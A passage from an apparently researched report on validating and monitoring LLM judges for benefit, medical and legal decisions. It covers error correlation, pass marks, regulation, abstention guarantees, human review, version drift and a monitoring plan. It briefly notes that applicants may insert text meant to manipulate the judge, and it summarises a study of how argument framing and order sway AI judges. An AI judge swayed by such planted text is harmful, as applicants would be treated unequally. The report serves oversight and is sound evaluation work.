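| Chance that all 2,000 are wrongly refused | almost zero | 15% |

So the shared error causes no more harm on average, but it makes the result all or nothing. A scheme may reasonably want to avoid a 15% chance of refusing every seasonal worker in the country.

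Sharing does cause more harm when people can try again. If two decision-makers each wrongly refuse a share *p* of qualifying applicants, and the correlation between their errors is φ, then

share refused by both = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

With *p* at 15% and 7,000 qualifying applicants, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Refused by both | Families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.3% | 158 |
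| 0.39 | 7.2% | 505 |
| 1 (the same judge again) | 15% | 1,050 |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli found between nine models on a language task. Caseworkers' errors are correlated too, because they share training and guidance and find the same files hard. The office can measure this correlation for its own caseworkers on the labelled files, and that measurement matters more to the argument than any general claim about people or machines.

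An error shared by every office is easier to correct, because changing one rubric corrects it everywhere, whereas 20 caseworkers would need retraining. But it may take longer to find, because the offices all give the same answer. When one office refuses seasonal workers and the next one doesn't, somebody may notice the difference.

### Pass marks from essay scoring

Automated scoring of exam essays has had explicit pass marks for years. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set three main ones:

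- Weighted kappa between the machine and a human rater must be at least 0.70.
- It may be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two human raters.
- The machine's average score may differ from the human average by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

Weighted kappa treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. The usual version squares them, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap:

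weighted κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement / average squared disagreement expected by chance)

The 0.70 threshold comes from the idea that machine scores should account for about half of the variance in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49.

These thresholds make sense for exams. An essay is often only one part of a test, so the other parts may dilute a one-point error. A score that is too high is about as bad as one that is too low, and a candidate can usually resit. A decision to deny someone treatment or detain them, by contrast, is a single yes or no, where one kind of error is much worse than the other and a later correction may not undo the harm.

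Two invented judges show what can go wrong. With only two verdicts, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals a year | 750 | 900 |
| Wrongful grants a year | 750 | 300 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Difference in average, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.13 |

Judge B passes if the kappa between two human experts is no higher than 0.83. Judge A fails, although it refuses 150 fewer families who qualify. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful grant, A's weighted error total is 3,750 and B's is 3,900, so the pass marks select the worse judge.

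The mark based on human agreement is also too lenient when that agreement is low. If two people agree with a kappa of only 0.33, as the NeurIPS committees did, a judge could pass with 0.23. The fixed minimum of 0.70 prevents this, but the committees themselves would fail it.

For high-stakes decisions, the office should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error before the test. Suppose it will accept wrongful refusals for at most 5% of qualifying applicants. In a test with 700 such applicants, it could approve the judge only if there were 25 or fewer wrongful refusals, because with 26 the upper end of the 95% interval would exceed 5%. It would also need limits for the groups that an error would harm most. It would be sensible to require the judge to outperform the caseworkers as well, but that alone would not be enough, since the caseworkers may themselves perform poorly.

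### What NIST asks of the statistics

A 5% limit means little until the office says which cases it covers. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this kind of question, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators openly state their statistical model and its assumptions.

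Above all, evaluators should say which of two accuracies they are reporting. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all similar questions. The two estimates may be almost the same, but their uncertainties differ. In an invented test of 1,000 grant files, for example, the judge is always right on 800 files, always wrong on 100 and right half the time on the other 100, so its accuracy is 85%.

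| | 95% interval, one run per file | 95% interval, ten runs per file |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 files | ± 1.0 points | ± 0.3 points |
| All similar applications | ± 2.2 points | ± 2.0 points |

Extra runs make the office much more certain about the files it tested but barely reduce its uncertainty about next year's applicants. If it reported ± 0.3 points as its uncertainty about future decisions, it would be badly overconfident.

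The publication also demonstrates *generalized linear mixed models*, a type of regression that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Keller and colleagues applied this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives an example in which a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On the first set, which used simple tables, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, but their results on each question were fairly consistent. On the second, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, their answers to the same question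 varied more. An office would respond to the first pattern by finding out which files cause trouble, and to the second by reducing the variation between runs.

NIST AI 800-3 helps an office say precisely what it has measured. It doesn't set a pass mark, so someone else still has to decide whether the result is good enough.

### What the law requires

The law doesn't set a minimum accuracy figure either. The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.

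Read literally, "consistently" refers to the system's overall performance. A judge that was right 85% of the time every month could meet this requirement while giving identical applicants different verdicts. Another paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which may cover this problem, but it sets no limit on them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

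These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and migration. One reason was that the technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public grant office that launched its judge in 2027 and did not change the design could have almost three years before it had to meet Article 15.

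American states have taken a different approach, based on the rights of the person affected. In Colorado, a law that applies from 1 January 2027 covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, health care, public benefits and several other matters. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the main duties:

- The organization must tell people that it uses such a tool.
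- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain the tool's role in plain language.
- People can correct wrong personal data and ask for a meaningful human review.
- The developer must document the tool's known limitations.

The summary mentions no minimum accuracy and no test of consistency. A refused applicant could challenge one decision, but the law would not require anyone to find out how many similar decisions were wrong. The details may still change. The state's rules were in draft when the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to them in late October (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the start (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

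California's rules for businesses begin on the same day but cover fewer systems. They apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a reviewer understands the output, considers the other evidence and has the power to change the decision, the rules do not cover the tool. Colorado's rules can cover a tool that only assists the reviewer.

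The California rules contain something close to a validity requirement. Businesses must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a human. A business that uses a tool only to assess ability for hiring or admission need not offer either if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A careful employer relying on this exemption would want the kind of evidence that validation produces.

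### AI in Medicare approvals

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, is running a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that, for 15 treatments, doctors must upload their reasons to an online portal, where an AI system assesses whether Medicare should pay. A different technology company runs the system in each state, and a clinician at the company must review any denial the AI recommends.

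It is unclear whether any of these systems is an LLM judge. Knowles does not identify the type of model, and a system that reads medical documents could use a language model, older machine learning, fixed rules or a mixture. The pilot is therefore not evidence for or against LLM judges, although the same questions about validation apply.

The reported problems include delays and unexpected denials. Officials promised answers within 72 hours, but a representative of Washington State's doctors said some patients had waited four weeks or more. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful back condition, was refused an injection three times, even after his doctors sent more documents. It isn't clear from Knowles's account whether those refusals were medically wrong. If they were, applying three times to the same system gave him much less protection than three independent opinions would have.

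Accuracy figures alone would also miss some of the harm. A system that eventually approved every justified treatment would score 100%, even if patients waited a month in pain. A proper evaluation would have independent doctors assess a random sample of approvals and denials without seeing the AI's decision, and report waiting times alongside each error rate. Medicare could also send the same requests to all six companies' systems and count how often they disagreed. The health economist Jeff Marr told Knowles that researchers and the public can find out very little about how the models work or what data they use.

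### Justice tools without public evaluations

Evidence is similarly lacking in the UK. Sargeant's (2026) review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice*, identified 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, at least 28 of which use language models. Only 7 of the 45 have a public evaluation, 37 have none, and one is still being evaluated. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 have no public evaluation.

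Many of these tools transcribe hearings, search documents, schedule cases or give legal information, and most are not judges in this sense. An error in a transcript may be easier to spot than an error in a verdict. Sargeant also points out that some organizations may have tested their tools privately, but private tests don't help a person whose case a tool has affected, or another office considering buying it.

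Three of the existing evaluations came from the government, which had developed the tools, three from academics and one from a vendor-commissioned study. In the wider British research, Sargeant found no study of what happened to individuals whose cases an AI-assisted process had sorted, advised on or decided. Researchers more often asked staff whether a tool saved time. Developers say 17 of the tools have human review, but no evaluation examined whether that review works.

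Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, shows that a good test can still leave little public evidence. It uses Anthropic's Claude to draft answers to people's legal and practical problems. Its developers ran a randomized trial that sent some questions to Caddy and others to a human supervisor, which is the comparison an office needs. They published selected results in a blog post but left out the sample size, the method of analysis and anything about the people who had asked for help. Six local offices already use Caddy, and a national expansion is planned for 2026.

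The evaluation in progress, a randomized trial of Housing Helper, may do better. Housing Helper is a chatbot that advises people on housing problems and drafts letters for them. The team published its protocol in December 2025 and expects results in spring 2027.

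## Limiting and monitoring use after approval

After approving its judge, the grant office can limit which cases the judge decides. A judge that is wrong on 15% of all applications may be wrong on only 3% of those where it is most confident. The judge could decide those and *abstain* on the rest, leaving them to people.

### Setting the level of confidence

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the level of confidence so that the error rate comes with a guarantee. The office picks the highest error rate it will accept, α, and the risk it will take that the guarantee fails, δ. The method then finds a confidence level λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

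P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

To find λ, the office runs the judge on labelled cases not used for anything else. It starts with a very strict λ, counts the errors among the cases that meet it, and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. It then lowers λ step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds α.

An invented judge gives these results on 1,000 labelled applications, with confidence in a refusal again equal to 100 minus the score.

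| Minimum confidence | Cases decided | Errors | Error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 650 | 26 | 4% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 800 | 56 | 7% | 8.7% |
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 17.0% |

If the office accepts at most 5% errors, it should set the level at 90%, and the judge will decide about half of the caseload. At a level of 80%, the observed error rate is 4%, but it could be below the limit by luck.

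Jung and colleagues measured how much this caution matters by repeating their experiments on 1,000 random splits of the data. The judges chose the better of two texts, with a target of 90% agreement with people for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

| How the level was set | Summaries: cases decided | Summaries: target met | Chatbots: cases decided | Chatbots: target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
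| GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% of splits | 95.2% | 0.1% of splits |
| GPT-4's observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Upper limit, with cheaper models tried first | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

They had set δ at 10%, so the last row shows what the method guarantees. These models are now old, but the mathematics applies to any judge, and a poor one will abstain more often.

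How often a judge must abstain also depends on the cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had small models check answers to factual questions. An unsure judge could search the web and try again before abstaining. The table shows the share of answers that one judge, Qwen3 14B, decided.

| Error rate allowed | Trivia, answers from Qwen3 8B | Multi-step questions, answers from Qwen3 8B | Multi-step questions, answers from Llama 3.1 70B |
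|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% | 7% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% | 31% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% | 53% |

On one set of questions, the searches raised the share that another judge could decide at a 20% error rate from 7% to 82%. In every test, the average error rate stayed at or below the limit. However, the proof covers only confidence levels fixed in advance, whereas the main method picks the best of many combinations on the same labels, which brings back the winner's curse. Badshah and colleagues also provide a stricter version that corrects for this.

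In the earlier example of 100 identical files, no judge can tell the 70 applicants who qualify from the other 30, so a judge with a limit of 10% has to abstain on all 100. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a lower bound on how often a system must abstain, whatever method it uses.

### Intervals around a score

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around each score instead of setting a minimum confidence. Suppose the panel rates hardship from 0 to 100 and the office grants at 60 or above. The office takes 99 files the panel has scored, measures the gap between the judge's score and the panel's on each, and sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th gap, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that gap is 12 points, each new applicant's interval extends 12 points either side of the judge's score. An applicant who scores 75 has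 an interval of 63 to 87 and gets a grant. One who scores 70 has an interval of 58 to 82, which includes the threshold, so a person decides.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the human score) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

They tested nine versions of the method on scales from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one version's intervals for the factual consistency of summaries were only 0.69 points wide and contained the human score 91% of the time. On a set of reasoning problems, another version reached 97%, but its intervals were 3.82 points wide out of a possible 4, so they barely narrowed down the score. Some versions with narrower intervals contained the human score well under 90% of the time on the smaller datasets, and one reached only 69%.

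Even if intervals contain the panel's score in 90% of all cases, more than 10% of the judge's decisions can be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes between these two error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intervals miss the panel's score, and the judge decides 500 of the cases. If all 100 misses are among those 500, with the interval and the panel's score on opposite sides of the threshold, 20% of the judge's decisions are wrong. An office that cares about wrong decisions should therefore limit the error rate among the cases the judge decides.

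### What an average guarantee leaves out

Both guarantees assume that the new cases and the labelled ones are drawn at random from the same pool. Small departures from this assumption may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set the level on some chatbots' answers and tested it on those of other chatbots, they still met the 85% target in 91% of splits, although the judges decided only 55.4% of cases. But the office cannot show by analysing old files that next year's will be similar.

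A guaranteed limit on the judge's error rate applies only to the average across all cases. Suppose the judge decides 5,000 applications a year and the limit is 5%, which allows 250 errors. If 100 of those applications come from people with a rare disability, the judge could be wrong about all 100 and still meet the limit. All 250 errors could also be wrongful refusals, and if the judge refused 500 applications in total, half of its refusals would be wrong.

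The office can set separate limits for refusals and for the groups it is most worried about, but each limit needs its own labels. A simpler option is to let the judge award grants but never refuse them, and have a person decide every case it would have refused. This protects applicants from wrongful refusals by the judge, but it doesn't protect the scheme from wrongful grants. Both options give only how often the judge is wrong about people in the same category, not the probability that it is wrong about a particular applicant.

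### Human review as a safeguard

People would have to decide the other 5,000 applications. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava's *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that reviewers needed about 24 to 36 minutes to assess one customer-service conversation. If each application also took 30 minutes, the office would need 2,500 hours of staff time a year.

The same study suggests that low confidence should not be the only reason to involve people. On two safety measures for telecom conversations, human scores were three to six times as high as those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The two models mostly agreed, so using one to check the other would not have revealed the difference from human scores.

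The cases that reach people are also harder than average. In Jung and colleagues' chatbot experiment, an average of 81.5% of human raters chose the majority answer on cases where the judges abstained, compared with 90.2% on the other cases. In the invented example, the judge makes 1,500 errors a year if it decides everything. With a minimum confidence of 90%, it makes 150, and people decide the 5,000 cases where it would have made the other 1,350. If people are wrong about 20% of those cases, the total falls to 1,150 errors. If they are wrong about 30%, it rises to 1,650, which is more than the judge would make alone.

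Many offices instead ask a person to approve each of the judge's verdicts. This helps only if reviewers notice wrong verdicts, and there is little evidence that they do. None of the public evaluations of British justice tools that Sargeant found tested whether reviewers catch errors. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which expert analysts readily followed an AI agent's choice of outcome measure. That choice was not necessarily a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how often experts miss an agent's errors.

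The office can check its reviewers by comparing the share of refusals they overturn with the judge's error rate in the earlier test, where 75 of 300 refusals were wrong. At that error rate, reviewers who overturn only 2% of refusals, or 6 of 300, catch at most 8% of the wrongful ones.

To measure the effect properly, the office has to test the person and the judge together. It can randomly assign closed files with reliable labels to different arrangements. Wrong verdicts should be about as common as in live work, because reviewers who see many errors become more suspicious. Mixing the files into the normal workload keeps reviewers from taking extra care. In this invented trial, the judge is wrong on 15% of files and caseworkers on 18%.

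| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 files |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 150 |
| Caseworker alone | 180 |
| Caseworker sees the judge's verdict, then decides | 146 |
| Caseworker decides first, and a second caseworker settles any disagreement with the judge | 77 |

In the third arrangement, caseworkers accept 80% of the judge's 150 wrong verdicts and reject 3% of its 850 correct ones, which makes 120 + 26 = 146 errors. The review takes a caseworker's time on every file and reduces the total by four errors, a result that testing the judge alone would not reveal.

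The last arrangement works better because the caseworker's opinion does not depend on the judge's. But the figure of 77 holds only if the judge and both caseworkers make independent errors. If they tend to get the same files wrong, the benefit will be smaller.

### Why approval expires

A new version of a judge model is a new measuring instrument, even if the vendor calls it an upgrade. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a study from July 2026, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a reliable gain in accuracy. Both were between the smallest Qwen model and the next one up, so no MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it. On one dataset, the largest Qwen model was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the smallest.

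A new version of a judge can be as accurate as the old one and still give different verdicts. Suppose the office's old and new judges are both right on 8,500 of 10,000 applications, but the new one corrects 500 of the old errors and makes 500 new ones. Then 1,000 applicants would get a different verdict. The office therefore has to repeat its tests for every new version, including its check of the confidence level below which the judge abstains.

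The cases a judge has to assess also change over time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three training methods to train three models to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. When judges trained on answers from older, weaker models had to judge answers from newer, stronger ones, accuracy fell in all nine combinations of model and method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than judges trained on the older ones. They also did fairly well on the older answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those. All the judges did somewhat worse on problems they had not seen in training.

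The grant office prompts its judge rather than training it, so these numbers don't apply directly. But its worked examples and labelled files also come from the past. If applicants used to write their own letters and now use AI assistants, the files may look different even if the applicants' circumstances are the same. A change in the share of applicants who qualify can also make a recalibrated judge's scores wrong.

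Some of this change is a response to the judge. Suppose letters that listed every debt used to come mostly from people in severe need, so the judge learned to score them highly. Once a charity publishes a template with such a list, every letter has one, and it no longer shows who is in need. Using the template is legitimate, but other applicants may add text meant to manipulate the judge rather than describe their circumstances. In both cases, average scores would rise while the share of applicants who qualify stayed the same. The office can detect this only by continuing to label new cases.

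### When a better argument wins

Applicants who can pay for help may also argue their case better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much the quality of an argument affects an AI judge's decision, using 15 real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so either side could reasonably have won.

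Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Each test gave a judge the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Twenty set-ups of judge models made 24,000 decisions. Because each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, a judge that ignored the arguments would let each win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore define

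persuadability = |wins by advocate A − wins by advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

A judge's persuadability is 0 if two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Every judge was persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time.

A low figure is not always good, because a judge that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one also treats advocates alike. Two further tests help to show which explanation applies. One reversed the order of the two sides, and the other gave the judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached before seeing any arguments.

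| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano looks the most independent in the first column, but it changed most of its verdicts when the order was reversed, so its verdicts were probably close to random.

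How an objection is presented can also affect the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time when the opposing argument was presented as a reply to its own earlier decision, compared with 11% otherwise. An office that uses a judge in appeals should therefore start a new session instead of letting the applicant argue with the first decision.

In Scottish Legal News' *Study* (June 2026), Suttle says that a judge should be open to persuasion, since there would otherwise be no point in letting the parties argue. A judge should be swayed by an argument that points out a relevant fact or rule it had missed, but not by one that only presents the same points more skilfully. The experiment could not fully separate these two effects. Advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case beat identical models that had not in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins,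 which suggests that content matters.

Human opinion did not settle the question either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100 (kappa = 0.12). Both graduates and the AI judges ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The study did not test how easily the same arguments sway human judges, so it does not show that AI judges are worse.

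The grant office can test for this fault by having a skilled adviser rewrite real letters without adding facts, then counting how many verdicts change. Under written rules, almost none should. A harder problem is that a good adviser also knows which facts to include. If one applicant mentions an eviction notice and another in the same position doesn't think to, the judge may be right about both files while the scheme treats the two people unequally. Adding a question about eviction to the application form would fix this, which a better prompt can't do.

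### A monitoring plan for the grant office

The office should freeze the whole judge, including the confidence level below which it abstains, and keep the raw output of every decision. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, accuracy rose by up to 32 points when two models debated before deciding, but the software had recorded answer A whenever it could not read a first verdict. Without the raw outputs, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

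An office that rents a model may not be able to keep using the same version. Suttle and Lillis had to replace Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through their research because it was no longer available. The contract should require notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available, so that the office can test the new one before using it to decide any cases.

Each week the office resubmits the same 200 control files, including some close to the threshold, and compares the verdicts with the original ones to detect changes in the judge. To detect changes in the applicants, which the control files can't reveal, experts review a random sample of 50 newly judged files each month without seeing the judge's verdict or score. The office should stratify this sample to include extra refusals.

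The office also sets limits in advance and names someone with the authority to stop the judge. The following numbers are invented.

| What the office checks | Normal result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts on the 200 control files, weekly | about 4 | 10 |
| Errors in 150 blind reviews, quarterly | 4 or 5 | 10 |
| Share of applications on which the judge abstains, monthly | 50% | 60% |
| Wrongful refusals of families with an eviction notice | 0 | 1 |

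If 2% of verdicts normally change, 10 or more changed verdicts would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 100. The quarterly limit would stop a judge with a 3% error rate less than 2% of the time. If the error rate had risen to 10%, the limit would stop the judge more than 90% of the time, but by the end of that quarter the judge would have made about 125 errors in 1,250 decisions. When the judge reaches a limit, people should therefore take over new applications and reopen the decisions it has made since the last satisfactory check.

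Appeals can reveal problems sooner and may expose a type of case that no tester considered. But they are a poor measure of how common errors are, because nobody appeals against a grant they should not have received, and not every refused applicant appeals. Suppose the judge wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two towns, only one of which has a free advice centre. If 40 people appeal in that town and 5 in the other, and all of them win, the judge will appear to make eight times as many wrong refusals in the town with the centre. If 120 of the year's 3,000 refusals are overturned, and the appeals were decided correctly, the office knows only that at least 4% of the refusals were wrong. To estimate the true rate, it needs the blind reviews, which also cover people who never appealed.
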